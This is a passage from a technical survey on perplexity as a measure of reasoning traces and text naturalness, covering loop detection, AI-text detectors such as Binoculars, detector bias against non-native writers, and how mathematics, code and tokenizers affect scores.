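A two-sided band, such as the earlier range of 2.0 to 2.5, would easily catch the looping trace with a perplexity of 1.13. But if the rest of a trace has an ordinary perplexity of 2.23, a loop must fill about 14 per cent of the text before the trace falls below the band, so a 10,000-token trace with 1,300 tokens of repetition would pass. Opposite faults can also cancel out. If half a trace is a loop at 0.03 nats per token and the other half is garbled text at 1.6 nats per token, the overall perplexity is 2.26, near the middle of the band.

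The right limits also depend on the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues discarded all text above their turning point in likelihood, using a single cutoff for every prompt, they removed almost nothing for some prompts and nearly half the samples for others. A band based on traces from before reinforcement learning has another weakness, because those traces may already contain loops. Pipis and colleagues found that Phi-4-reasoning looped in 43 per cent of responses with greedy decoding, and a version with some added reinforcement learning looped in 45 per cent. A band fitted to Phi-4-reasoning's greedy traces would include loops in the normal range.

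**Scoring only the first occurrence of repeated spans** stops copies from lowering the average. One computes surprisal for the full trace, then leaves every token in a long span that has already appeared out of the average. The ten-token sentence in the table would keep its perplexity of 20.1 however often it was repeated. But this hides the loop completely. The 32,000-token trace would score 2.23, the same as its first 4,000 tokens, although seven-eighths of it is repetition. A report therefore needs to give the share of tokens left out alongside the corrected score.

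Exact matching also misses loops that change slightly each time. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026) describes a trace that kept returning to the same candidate answer, 5694, in nearly identical passages. A small change in each passage breaks up the longest matches, but the surrounding words still get the low surprisal of copied text. Matching shorter spans would catch more of these loops, but it would also remove mathematical expressions that must recur in the argument.

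A separate repetition count measures the problem directly, but the result depends heavily on the threshold. When Pipis and colleagues loosened their rule to flag any response in which a ten-token sequence appeared ten times, the share of QwQ-32B responses flagged under greedy decoding rose from 4 to 49 per cent. They read responses that only the looser rule had flagged, and nearly all were false alarms, such as a trace that kept using the same algebraic expression. Longer traces will also tend to have higher counts even if nothing is wrong with them, because some repetition of short sequences is unavoidable as a text grows (*Building Multilingual Bridges*, 2026).

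Twist and colleagues looked for a repeated region of at least 2,000 characters at the end of the trace, containing at least three full cycles. They acknowledge that this strict test can miss short loops and loops that repeat meaning rather than wording. *RATIO* (2026) measures the share of four-token sequences that occur more than once in a trace, along with duplicate lines and the longest run of a single token, which would catch some kinds of filler. It warns that a criterion applied to the whole trace can overlook repetition confined to one part.

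Failing to detect loops in meaning is a serious gap because they often appear before exact repetition. Duan and colleagues found that models circled through the same ideas in different words before they began to repeat sentences exactly. Pipis and colleagues describe a trace in which the model made a mistake about divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction, and then started again with the same mistake several times. Counting repeated sequences could easily fail to flag such a trace, and its perplexity might look ordinary too.

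Reducing the repetition count doesn't guarantee more varied writing either. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) compares GPT-2 with a version trained to avoid repetition. The share of repeated four-token sequences fell from 0.584 to 0.004, but the new model's texts resembled one another more than GPT-2's did. A developer who trained against a repetition count could likewise end up with reasoning traces that don't loop but are all similar to one another.

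Some problems require repetitive reasoning. A model checking whether 391 is prime might write "391 is not divisible by 2", then the same sentence with 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, before finding that 17 is a factor. The reference model soon predicts everything except the changing number, so perplexity falls, and a count of repeated short sequences rises. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), which tests alarms for degenerate text, treats enumeration and brute-force search as healthy but doesn't test whether its detectors can distinguish them from degeneration.

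A prompted model can take the purpose of the repetition into account. *Reasoning Quality Matters* (2026) uses a prompt that asks a grader to flag sustained mechanical repetition and garbled output, but to ignore formulas, code, structured lists and ordinary reuse of technical terms. The grader should therefore not flag the search for factors of 391. But it also has instructions not to judge whether the reasoning is useful, so a trace that confirmed the same correct step five times, in different words each time, would probably pass.

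## Human and machine writing compared

Loops are an extreme case, but even fluent machine prose usually has lower perplexity than human prose on the same subject. Developers of AI-text detectors have long relied on this difference. A trace with lower perplexity may therefore be less natural in the second sense, resemblance to human writing. However, prose from recent models can have higher perplexity than human prose when the scorer is simple enough.

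### Why machine text usually scores lower

Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, measured the gap in Czech. They had GPT-4o write counterparts to texts from the Czech National Corpus, Wikipedia and online news, and scored both sets with Llama 3.2 1B, a small base model. The table shows their average surprisals converted to perplexities.

| Czech text | Written by people | Written by GPT-4o |
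|---|---|---|
| National corpus | 27 | 8.4 |
| Online news | 17 | 6.6 |
| Wikipedia | 11 | 5.3 |

Part of the gap comes from sampling. Suppose a model gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.7, which Al Ali and colleagues used for the corpus texts, the model picks them with probabilities of about 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05. Average surprisal under the original probabilities drops from 0.90 to 0.78 nats, so perplexity drops from 2.45 to 2.19 although the model is the same. But machine text isn't inherently predictable. When Holtzman and colleagues sampled from GPT-2 without restriction, the text had almost twice the perplexity of human writing.

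Tuning probably contributes too. A base model imitates the varied writing on the web, while a chat model has learned a much narrower range of helpful, orderly answers. This lowers the entropy of the chat model's output, which tends to lower the score.

The author model and the reference model were also trained on much of the same text. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, suggest that modern language models resemble one another because they have nearly identical components and are trained on similar web data. Al Ali and colleagues found that text from a large Llama model had a perplexity of 7.2, slightly below the 8.4 for GPT-4o's text, and they suspect this is because the scorer was also a Llama model.

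Genre affects perplexity as much as authorship does in these figures. The human Wikipedia articles have a perplexity of 11, which is far closer to that of GPT-4o's imitations of the national corpus than to that of the human texts in that corpus. A cutoff that labeled every text below 15 as machine-written would misclassify the average human Wikipedia article.

### From a threshold to Binoculars

*DetectGPT* (2023) describes the usual method at the time as averaging a text's log-probability per token and classifying the text as machine-written if the average is above a threshold, which is equivalent to setting a maximum perplexity. GLTR, a 2019 tool by Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, also used each token's rank, which *Beemo* (2024) defines as its position when the model's vocabulary is sorted from most to least likely. A token with a probability of 0.04 might be the most likely option in one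 place and the tenth most likely in another, so rank also shows how many more likely options the writer passed over.

DetectGPT compares a text with slightly altered versions of itself. A second model rewrites a few words at a time, the scoring model computes the log-probability of each version, and the detector measures how much higher the original scores than the rewrites. Text sampled from a model tends to sit near a local peak, where almost any change makes it less probable. Human text usually isn't near such a peak, so rewriting it makes little difference on average. For example, a drop from −200 for the original to an average of −215 for its rewrites suggests a machine author, whereas a human text might go from −240 to −241. The method is slow because the model has to score every rewrite. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) avoids the repeated scoring by using the model's probabilities at each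 position.

A harder problem is that the detector normally doesn't have the prompt. Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Without that request as context, "capybara" and "astrophysics" are surprising together, so the reply had higher perplexity than the average human text in their data. A prompt such as "1, 2, 3," has the opposite effect, because anyone would continue it with "4, 5, 6", which has low perplexity.

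The Binoculars detector therefore compares the text's surprisal with the surprisal expected in that context. By default it uses two related models, Falcon-7B and its chat version, Falcon-7B-Instruct.

1. The chat model scores the text, which gives its average surprisal per token.
2. At each position, the base model supplies a probability for every possible next token. The program calculates how surprised the chat model would be, on average, if the next token were drawn from those probabilities.
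3. Averaging that expected surprisal over all positions gives what Hans and colleagues call the log cross-perplexity.
4. The Binoculars score is the actual surprisal divided by the expected surprisal. A score below 0.901 counts as machine-written.

Suppose only three tokens are possible at some position. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the chat model gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The expected surprisal is 0.5 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 2.30, or 1.08 nats. If the text contains the first token, the actual surprisal is 0.51, about half the expected value. If it contains the third, the actual surprisal is 2.30, about twice the expected value. Both figures are higher in an open context than in a predictable one, so taking their ratio cancels much of the prompt's effect.

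Using one model for both jobs would turn this into a ratio version of the check by Mudireddy and colleagues, which compares a text's surprisal with the entropy of the model's predictions. Hans and colleagues found that a pair of models works best, though one model works nearly as well. They reason that a person's word choices should differ from the first model's predictions more than the second model's predictions do.

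The division used in Binoculars helps most when false positives must be very rare. With a threshold that wrongly flags one human text in 10,000, perplexity under Falcon detected 65 per cent of ChatGPT's news articles and Binoculars detected 95 per cent. For student essays, the figures were 78 and 98 per cent.

Binoculars still doesn't directly test whether a machine wrote the text. If the base model wrote a long text by unrestricted sampling, and the detector had the same context, the actual surprisal would match the expected surprisal on average. The score would then be close to 1, which is also about the average for human text. A score well below 1 therefore indicates text that is more predictable than the base model's unrestricted samples, whether because of restricted sampling, tuning or something else.

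### Famous texts and random tokens

Memorisation is another cause of low surprisal. Mudireddy and colleagues found very low surprisal in novels that their model had memorised, and Hans and colleagues used 11 well-known texts, all written by people, to test whether Binoculars corrects for this. The table shows some of those texts, along with the capybara passage, whose expected surprisal is calculated from the other two figures. Surprisals are in nats per token.

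| Text | Actual surprisal | Expected surprisal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on the capybara | 2.20 | 3.01 | 0.73 |
| US Constitution | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| "I have a dream" speech | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| Excerpt from *Cosmos* | 2.39 | 2.83 | 0.85 |
| "Blowin' in the Wind" | 1.12 | 1.22 | 0.92 |
| "To Fall in Love with You" | 3.30 | 3.27 | 1.01 |

Binoculars correctly classified the two Bob Dylan songs as human-written. Their perplexities differ widely, at about 3 and 27, because one is famous and the other was never released, but their Binoculars scores are fairly close. Binoculars classified the Constitution, the speech and the *Cosmos* excerpt as machine-written. Hans and colleagues don't regard this as simply a mistake. On their account, Binoculars estimates how likely a similar language model would be to generate a text, and a model could well produce the Constitution if asked.

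Hans and colleagues scored random sequences of tokens from Falcon's vocabulary. The average was about 1.35, further from the machine range than ordinary human writing, and the detector classified the sequences as human with high confidence. If a policy's traces degenerated into random words, their scores would move towards the human range and then beyond it.

### Essays by non-native English writers

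The most serious errors affect ordinary people who write predictably. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven popular detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum and dated from 2020 or earlier. On average, the detectors flagged 61 per cent of the TOEFL essays as machine-written, compared with 5 per cent of the American ones. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, which had significantly lower perplexity under GPT-2 XL than the rest.

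Liang and colleagues then asked ChatGPT to make the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays more like a native speaker's. Perplexity rose, and the average share flagged fell from 61 to 12 per cent, so machine editing made the essays look more human to the detectors. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, perplexity fell and the share flagged rose from 5 to 57 per cent. Those flags are harder to call false, because ChatGPT had rewritten the essays. But ChatGPT had edited both sets and the flags moved in opposite directions, so the detectors were clearly responding to the choice of words.

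Later studies dispute how widely the result applies. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. Jiang, of the testing organisation ETS, and her colleagues built detectors specifically for essays in the GRE, a graduate admissions test, and reported nearly 100 per cent accuracy. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, cites that work as evidence that carefully developed detectors need not be biased, and notes that Liang and colleagues used a small dataset. Hans and colleagues report that Binoculars correctly classified 99.67 per cent of essays from a website for learners of English, with or without grammar corrections.

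Al Ali and colleagues ran a newer commercial detector on the original essays. It flagged 23 per cent of the TOEFL sample and none of the American sample, so the bias had shrunk but not disappeared. The detector's output barely correlated with surprisal, which suggests that the remaining errors have another cause.

Al Ali and colleagues found the opposite difference in Czech, where essays by non-native speakers had a perplexity of about 32, compared with 24 for native schoolchildren. A limited vocabulary makes text more predictable, but grammar mistakes make it less so. They think that mistakes have the larger effect in Czech because its word forms are more complex. So perplexity doesn't consistently identify non-native writers either, and the direction of the error depends on the language.

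*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) used a much larger sample of 135,389 academic documents by non-native writers, each in its original version and as revised by a professional editor. On documents from before ChatGPT, a standard log-likelihood detector flagged 99.8 per cent of the originals and 99.9 per cent of the edited versions as machine-written. Non-native English can't be the main reason for the high rates, because a native speaker's corrections made no difference. More likely, the threshold was wrong for academic prose. Binoculars flagged practically none of the same documents. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25.2 per cent before editing and 31.6 per cent afterwards, perhaps because removing mistakes makes a text more predictable.

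Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, explains what a likelihood score leaves out. If only two sources were possible, the best evidence about a text x would be

log [ P_A(x) / P_H(x) ]

where P_A is the probability that the machine would produce the text and P_H the probability that a person would. Perplexity under a reference model is at best a stand-in for the first probability. A simple sentence in a learner's essay has a fairly high probability from either source, so its low perplexity says little about who wrote it. The second probability isn't even well defined, because, as Schnell points out, a mathematician, a novelist and a schoolchild don't draw from one common distribution of human writing.

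### Likelihood-based detection in 2026

Researchers still use these methods as baselines. *SPADE* (2026) tests Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT with pairs of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models as well as the older Falcon pair. Some recent detectors use perplexity in other ways. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) shuffles a text and measures how much its perplexity changes, because the change is typically larger for machine text. It reports wrongly flagging about 0.1 per cent of human texts, a fifth of the rate for Binoculars.

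Perplexity alone still separates the writing of older chat models from human writing reasonably well. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) compared human answers to questions with answers of similar length from ChatGPT and Mistral-7B, using GPT-2 and related models as scorers. A randomly chosen machine answer was more predictable (had lower perplexity) than a randomly chosen human answer about 91 per cent of the time.

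Essays by newer models have a different pattern of perplexity. Hao scored GRE essays with GPT-2 and trained a detector for each of several OpenAI models, using the perplexity of the whole essay and of its sentences. Detectors trained on essays by GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1 or o3-mini worked well on essays by the other three, but generally did poorly on essays by o4-mini and GPT-5. A detector trained on essays from all the models worked very well on each of them, so the newer essays still had a recognisable pattern. Hao doesn't say whether their perplexity was higher or lower than that of the older models' essays.

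### Recent models and rare word combinations

Clark and colleagues do report a direction in their October 2026 study. They collected text from 14 models. Nine were at or near the frontier: four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models: the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and the base, instruct and reasoning versions of Olmo 3 7B.

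For scoring, they built a separate trigram model for each setting from the corpus in the table.

| Setting | Models | Machine text | Corpus behind the trigram model | Human text scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 120 conversations | Film and TV subtitles | None |
| Coding | 9 | 45 sessions | StackExchange | None |
| Essays | 14 | 980 essays | Wikipedia | 2,934 student essays |

In the chat and coding settings, another model played the user for up to about a dozen turns. Clark and colleagues also had human text for those settings, but scoring it would have been unfair because they had used it to build the trigram models. Only the essays therefore allow a direct comparison between the perplexity of model and human writing. American students in grades 6 to 12 wrote the human essays on the same assignments, and each essay had received one of the top two marks.

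All nine frontier and near-frontier models used more rare word combinations than the students did. Misspellings can't explain the gap, because Clark and colleagues did not correct the students' spelling, and any errors should have raised the human scores. The Llama models and the Olmo base and instruct models were closest to the students on these measures.

To compare different wordings of the same content, they also translated every machine-written sentence into Japanese and back with a translation model. In all three settings, the original wording had higher trigram perplexity than the retranslation for almost all the frontier and near-frontier models. It also contained more adjacent word pairs that never occur in the reference corpus. The effect was smaller in essays, which the models wrote in reply to a single prompt, than in long conversations.

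Translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording, as Clark and colleagues acknowledge, so perplexity should drop somewhat no matter who wrote the original. Differences between models are better evidence. The same translation barely changed the scores of the Llama models and the Olmo base model. Within the Olmo family, the effect grew from the base model to the instruct model to the reasoning model, where it was as large as in the frontier models. Clark and colleagues sampled all three at the same temperature, so sampling doesn't explain the trend. However, the three models differ in more than reinforcement learning, and the base model wrote only essays.

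The trend isn't inevitable. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons across the measures of difficulty and the three settings. In eight of them the confidence intervals didn't overlap.

### A penalty on length

Clark and colleagues suspect that training for mathematics and code favours dense wording, because it rewards correct answers and doesn't require anyone to understand the text. They tested part of this idea by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Many events had two correct phrasings, one slightly shorter, such as "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote". The reward was 1 for a correct sentence in the right format, minus a penalty λ for each token.

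With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy shifts the log-odds of the shorter phrasing by

λ × (tokens saved) / β

This follows from the formula given earlier for the best penalised policy. With the study's values of β = 0.04 and λ = 0.1, saving one token multiplies the odds of choosing the shorter phrasing by about 12. If the model used to choose equally often between two phrasings that differ by one token, it would now choose the shorter one 92 per cent of the time.

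The trained models behaved much as the formula predicts. With the KL penalty, they moved gradually towards shorter phrasings as λ rose. Without it, even the smallest length penalty made them drop an optional "that" in over 98 per cent of the trained constructions, whereas people include or omit it depending on context. With neither penalty, the preference drifted in no consistent direction, ranging from 0 to 100 per cent between repeated runs.

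The habit also spread to phrases with an optional "that" which had not appeared in training, such as "sure that". Clark and colleagues also tested four unrelated constructions, but only one shifted, from "the roof of the old house" to "the old house's roof", and only without the KL penalty. The experiment shows that pressure for brevity can change a model's grammar beyond what it was trained on. It doesn't establish that this happened to the frontier models, whose training they couldn't observe.

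In the main study, Clark and colleagues analysed only the final reply to each message, so the text included no reasoning traces or anything a model wrote between tool calls. A reply is addressed to a user, and developers can reward its clarity directly. Traces usually lack this pressure to be clear, so their wording could be stranger, but the study didn't test this.

### Why the two findings differ

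Machine text has lower perplexity than human text in the detection studies, but higher perplexity in the essays that Clark and colleagues scored. Both results fit the earlier identity that average surprisal is the author's entropy plus its divergence from the reference. Suppose tuning lowers a model's entropy from 2.0 to 1.0 nats per token. If its divergence rises from 0.5 to 1.0, average surprisal falls from 2.5 to 2.0, but if its divergence rises to 2.0, average surprisal rises to 3.0. Models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4o wrote conventional text with low entropy. More recent models may have equally low entropy but write less conventionally.

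The author model clearly matters, because Clark and colleagues found large differences between models under the same scorer. The scorer probably matters too. A trigram model has only two words of context, so it assigns "calendar it" (one of their examples, meaning to put something in a calendar) the same low probability every time. A neural reference model can use the whole conversation, so such phrases may become less surprising as they are repeated, as private shorthand does. A recent reference model may also have learned them from machine-written web pages. Scoring the same 980 essays with a trigram model and a neural base model would show how much of the reversal comes from the scorer.

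In all these cases, perplexity measures how well one model predicts a text. The Constitution has low perplexity because the model has memorised it, a TOEFL essay because its vocabulary is small, and a ChatGPT answer because a similar model wrote it. A trace can therefore match the score of human writing without resembling it. If people's worked solutions had a perplexity of 12 and that of a policy's traces rose from 6 to 12 during training, the policy might have learned to write more like a person, or it might have started inserting a random word every few lines.

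## How mathematics, code and numbers score

Most of the texts compared so far were essays, news articles or conversations, whereas reasoning traces are full of algebra, code and numbers. Simple reference models trained on encyclopedia articles give technical writing high perplexity even when it is clear, which is a common complaint about the measure. Modern language models usually give mathematics and code lower perplexity than news, so with them a trace is more likely to look natural merely because it contains a lot of formulas.

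### Three sources of surprise

Technical text can have high surprisal because a symbol is rare, because the content is unpredictable, or because several continuations are reasonable.

If "≡" was very rare in the reference model's training text, the model will give it a low probability even in a correct statement about remainders. Some characters are so rare that the tokenizer has no token for them and splits them into bytes. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, counted these fragments for Qwen3.8. They made up only 0.63 per cent of tokens in mathematical web pages, though this was about 14 times the share in ordinary English web pages.

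Unpredictable content raises a trace's perplexity however well it is written. Suppose a trace includes an arbitrary six-digit number as a test case. If all million values are equally likely, the number has a surprisal of log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. When the trace repeats the number later, the reference model can copy it. If each digit then has a probability of 0.99, the whole number has a surprisal of 0.06 nats. A calculated number can have low surprisal even the first time it appears, because a model that can multiply will assign a high probability to 391 after "17 × 23 =".

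Branching points are places where several continuations make sense. After finding that x is 5, a solver might stop, check the answer or try a second method. If the reference model gives each of these a probability of one third, whichever one the policy produces adds log 3, or about 1.1 nats, of surprisal, even though none of them is strange.

Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, use a decomposition that helps to separate rarity from the rest. By Bayes' rule, the surprisal of a token x in a context c is

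−log p(x | c) = −log p(x) − log [ p(c | x) / p(c) ]

The first term measures how rare the token is overall, and the second subtracts how much the context helps predict it. Suppose "≤" makes up one token in 100,000, for a rarity of 11.5 nats, but has a probability of 0.2 at a particular point in an inequality. The context reduces its surprisal by 9.9 nats, to 1.6. The digit 7 might make up one token in 100, for a rarity of 4.6 nats, but in a random number its probability is only 0.1, so its surprisal is 2.3 nats, higher than that of the much rarer "≤".

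### Web filters trained on encyclopedia prose

The evidence for a penalty comes mostly from projects that filter web pages to make training data. For *CCNet*, Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) trained a 5-gram model, which predicts each token from the four before it, on Wikipedia in each of 48 languages. They scored web pages with these models and split each language's pages into three equal parts by perplexity.

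Journalism and other well-written text ended up in the part with the lowest perplexity. The part with the highest perplexity contained some valid text whose vocabulary was unlike Wikipedia's, including blog comments and specialist forums full of jargon, so Wenzek and colleagues chose not to delete anything based on its score. Deleting the highest-perplexity part would remove those forums, and probably much code and mathematics too, since both look even less like an encyclopedia article. A 5-gram model also predicts each token from only the previous four, so it can't copy a long number or a variable name from earlier in the page, and the tenth use may have as high a perplexity as the first.

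Many projects have nevertheless used such models to discard text. *Rethinking KenLM* (2024) lists several and attributes the popularity of KenLM, the software usually used for this, to its speed on ordinary processors. The method works well for removing some kinds of damaged text. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes using the CCNet models to remove badly scanned documents, choosing a cutoff by hand for each collection.

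*OpenWebMath* (Paster, Dos Santos et al., 2023) collected mathematical web pages using three filters in sequence. Its KenLM filter was trained on ProofPile, a collection of mathematical papers, textbooks and forum answers.

1. A language classifier removed pages that were not in English.
2. A second classifier estimated the probability that a page was mathematical. Pages with formulas in LaTeX, the standard typesetting language for mathematics, needed a probability above 0.17, and pages without them needed 0.8.
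3. The KenLM model removed pages with a perplexity above 15,000.

That last cutoff is much higher than the perplexities of 2 or 3 in earlier examples, partly because a 5-gram model predicts far less well than a modern language model. Paster and colleagues also wanted their filters to be lenient, because they would rather keep a few well-written pages that weren't mathematical than risk losing relevant mathematics.

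They also trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on different texts and measured their perplexity on two sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the results for school word problems from GSM8K and for the number theory part of the harder MATH benchmark. The Pile is a general collection of text.

| Training text | Tokens (billions) | Word problems | Number theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 14.7 | 2.20 | 1.92 |
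| The Pile | 300 | 1.94 | 1.75 |
| ProofPile | 14.7 | 2.24 | 1.73 |
| OpenWebMath | 14.7 | 1.91 | 1.69 |

The model trained on OpenWebMath predicted both sets better than the one trained on 20 times as much general text. Part of the penalty on mathematics therefore comes from the reference model's training data. But the ProofPile model, which did well on number theory, had the highest perplexity of all the models on word problems. A reference model trained mainly on research papers may assign high perplexity to simple, everyday sentences about apples and bus fares.

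How rare a text looks also depends on the training mixture. Seo and colleagues built a filter that uses only token frequencies and tested it on English text with some Chinese added. When the Chinese text was 1 per cent of the size of the English, the filter classified nearly all of it as noise. When the share of Chinese was large enough, the filter began to classify it as ordinary text. A reference model trained on only a little code or algebra could likewise score them as unnatural.

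### Source code is more predictable than English

Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012) found in *On the Naturalness of Software* that code scores well under a model trained on code, so technical writing is not inherently surprising. They compared ten Java projects with two standard collections of English, one of mixed American prose and one of classic books. They removed the comments from the code so that English sentences inside it wouldn't affect the result.

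For each project and for the English text, they trained models on 90 per cent of the lines and tested them on the rest, repeating this with ten random splits. The simplest models used only the frequency of each token, and the largest used the nine preceding tokens. Average surprisal for English fell from about 10 bits per token to just under 8, a perplexity of a little under 256. Surprisal was far lower for Java, in some cases below 2 bits, a perplexity of less than 4.

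To test whether Java's simple grammar explained the predictability of its code, Hindle and colleagues trained a model on each of ten projects and tested it on the other nine. Surprisal was always higher than on held-out lines from the model's own project. Much of the predictability therefore comes from names and habits particular to one project. A modern reference model can pick these up from its context window, so the surprisal of code should fall as a trace goes on.

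*Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) extended the finding from Java to many programming languages, though Haskell was somewhat closer to English than the others. Java remained more repetitive than English after several adjustments for grammar. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) reports a gap of 3 to 4 bits per token under simple models, which makes Java 8 to 16 times more predictable than English.

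Rahman, Palani and Rigby (2019), in *Natural Software Revisited*, showed that these comparisons exaggerate the difference. Much of a program consists of brackets, semicolons and other tokens that the syntax requires. When they removed these, code was only slightly more predictable than English. They also compared code with technical discussions from StackOverflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, instead of general English, and found the two about equally repetitive. *Combining Code Embedding with Static Analysis for Function-Call Completion* (2020) cites related findings that variable and function names account for most of the entropy in code.

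A block of code can lower a trace's perplexity just by adding predictable tokens such as semicolons. The parts that syntax doesn't dictate, such as names, may be about as hard to predict as English words, and they are also the parts most likely to confuse a reader.

### Mathematics under current models

Modern models, too, predict mathematics papers better than news. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) tested 80 base models on text published in July 2026, with 500 samples in each of 14 categories. It reports compressed size as a percentage of original size, and multiplying that percentage by 0.08 gives bits per byte. For Gemma-4-31B, fiction took 0.73 bits per byte, news 0.60, mathematics papers 0.48, Python 0.33 and C++ 0.25. All 25 models in the paper's main table, the smallest of which has half a billion parameters, compressed Python more than mathematics papers, and mathematics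 papers more than news.

Formula syntax has low perplexity because much of it is obligatory. In LaTeX, a fraction starts with "\frac{", and once the numerator ends, the next characters are almost always "}{". An opening bracket needs a closing one. Algebra is also predictable because most lines repeat the line above with one change. After "3x + 7 = 22, so 3x =", a model that can do the subtraction will predict 15, and one that can't will still predict a number.

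Repeated notation should make a long text easier to predict as it goes on. Tan and colleagues compared three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four kinds of scientific paper, following each document from its first kilobyte to its 32nd. All three models predicted text better with more context, and each improved fastest on mathematics. The researchers didn't test why, but papers that define their symbols early and use them throughout would produce this result.

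Tokenizers cut mathematics into shorter pieces, which lowers its perplexity further. Zhang and colleagues found that a Qwen3.8 token covers 4.43 bytes of English web text on average, but 3.47 bytes of code and 3.28 of mathematics. Qwen3.5-9B has the same vocabulary, so these averages can be combined with its scores in *Uncheatable Eval* to estimate its perplexities. The estimates are rough because the two studies used different texts.

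| Text | Bits per byte | Bytes per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.69 | 4.43 | 8.3 |
| Mathematics papers | 0.48 | 3.28 | 3.0 |
| Python | 0.36 | 3.47 | 2.4 |

If tokens in mathematics were as long as those in web text, the perplexity of the papers would be about 4.4 instead of 3.0. The tokenizer therefore accounts for a noticeable part of the gap between mathematics and news, but less than half. A trace that moves from prose to equations will thus usually score better under such a model, even if a reader would prefer the prose.

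### How tokenizers split numbers

Tokenizers also split numbers differently. Qwen3.8's tokenizer uses one token per digit, while MiniMax-M3.1-Flash's groups up to three digits into one token. Digits make up 4.7 per cent of Qwen3.8's tokens in English web text but 14.9 per cent in mathematics, so this difference affects traces more than it affects most other text.

A fresh six-digit number has a total surprisal of 13.8 nats whether it is split into six tokens or two. The average is 2.3 nats per token (a perplexity of 10) with six tokens and 6.9 nats per token (a perplexity of 1,000) with two. Within a longer text, this difference matters most when the number recurs. The table starts with 100 tokens that average 0.5 nats, then adds one fresh number and ten copies of it at 0.06 nats each.

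| Text | Perplexity, one digit per token | Perplexity, three digits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens without the number | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| With one fresh number | 1.83 | 1.87 |
| With ten copies as well | 1.47 | 1.70 |

Under the one-digit tokenizer, the ten copies add 60 very predictable tokens, which lower the text's perplexity below what it was without the number. Under the three-digit tokenizer, they add only 20, and perplexity stays above that level. Two researchers with equally good reference models could therefore disagree about whether a trace full of large numbers looks more or less natural than one without them.

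### Where the surprise falls in a trace

Token-level studies show that surprise in reasoning traces is very unevenly distributed. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had Qwen3-8B solve problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests at a temperature of 1, and recorded the model's entropy at each of more than a million tokens. Entropy was below 0.01 nats for 50.64 per cent of the tokens and above 0.672 nats for only 20 per cent. The lower half therefore contributes at most 0.005 nats to the average entropy, while the top fifth contributes at least 0.134 nats.

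Among tokens that occurred more than 100 times, those with the lowest average entropy were often word endings, pieces of code and parts of formulas. Those with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "since" and "suppose", which connect pieces of reasoning or introduce an assumption. Many of these words start sentences, which fits the step-length bias described earlier.

The high-entropy positions also matter for getting the right answer. Wang and colleagues changed the temperature separately for tokens above and below the 0.672 entropy threshold. Lowering the temperature for tokens above the threshold reduced accuracy much more than lowering it for tokens below. Raising it for tokens below the threshold could make the model produce nonsense. So a trace needs some unpredictability at its branching points, and a policy that always chose the most predictable continuation there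 would score better but solve fewer problems.

These figures are entropies under the model that wrote the traces, and a separate reference model might assign low probability to different tokens. But the unevenness also appears in other studies. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that in two large sets of mathematical traces, most tokens have very low entropy and only one in 200 exceeds about 1.6 nats. *HE-SNR* (2026) measured entropy on the answers to 5,000 mathematics questions under four base models. The values clustered around log 1, log 2 and log 3, as they would if the models often had one, two or three equally likely tokens to choose from.

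Numerals seem to be among the more predictable tokens in traces. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examines the effect of keeping only part of a trace. On mathematical tasks, keeping the lowest-entropy tokens generally preserved accuracy better than keeping random ones, but excluding numbers from the selection removed the advantage. Many of the useful low-entropy tokens must therefore have been numbers, presumably ones the model had copied or calculated.

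Formulas don't always have lower perplexity than connecting words. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) groups tokens by the model's uncertainty about the next token and by how widely its attention spreads over the context. One of the two high-uncertainty groups contains many symbols and formula-heavy tokens. "So" and "because" appear in a low-uncertainty group, although Wang and colleagues list "because" among the high-entropy words. Anyone who scores traces should measure which tokens have high perplexity under their own reference model before deciding which ones to correct for.

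*OPERA* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a training method for open-ended tasks such as creative writing, measured perplexity along reasoning traces, averaged over a moving window of 25 tokens. The median stayed low and steady for most of the length, and the peaks that were marked, at words such as "but" and "wait", were densest in the first 2,500 tokens. But the analysis could mark peaks only at words on a preset list of such expressions, so it can't show that peaks occur mainly at those words.

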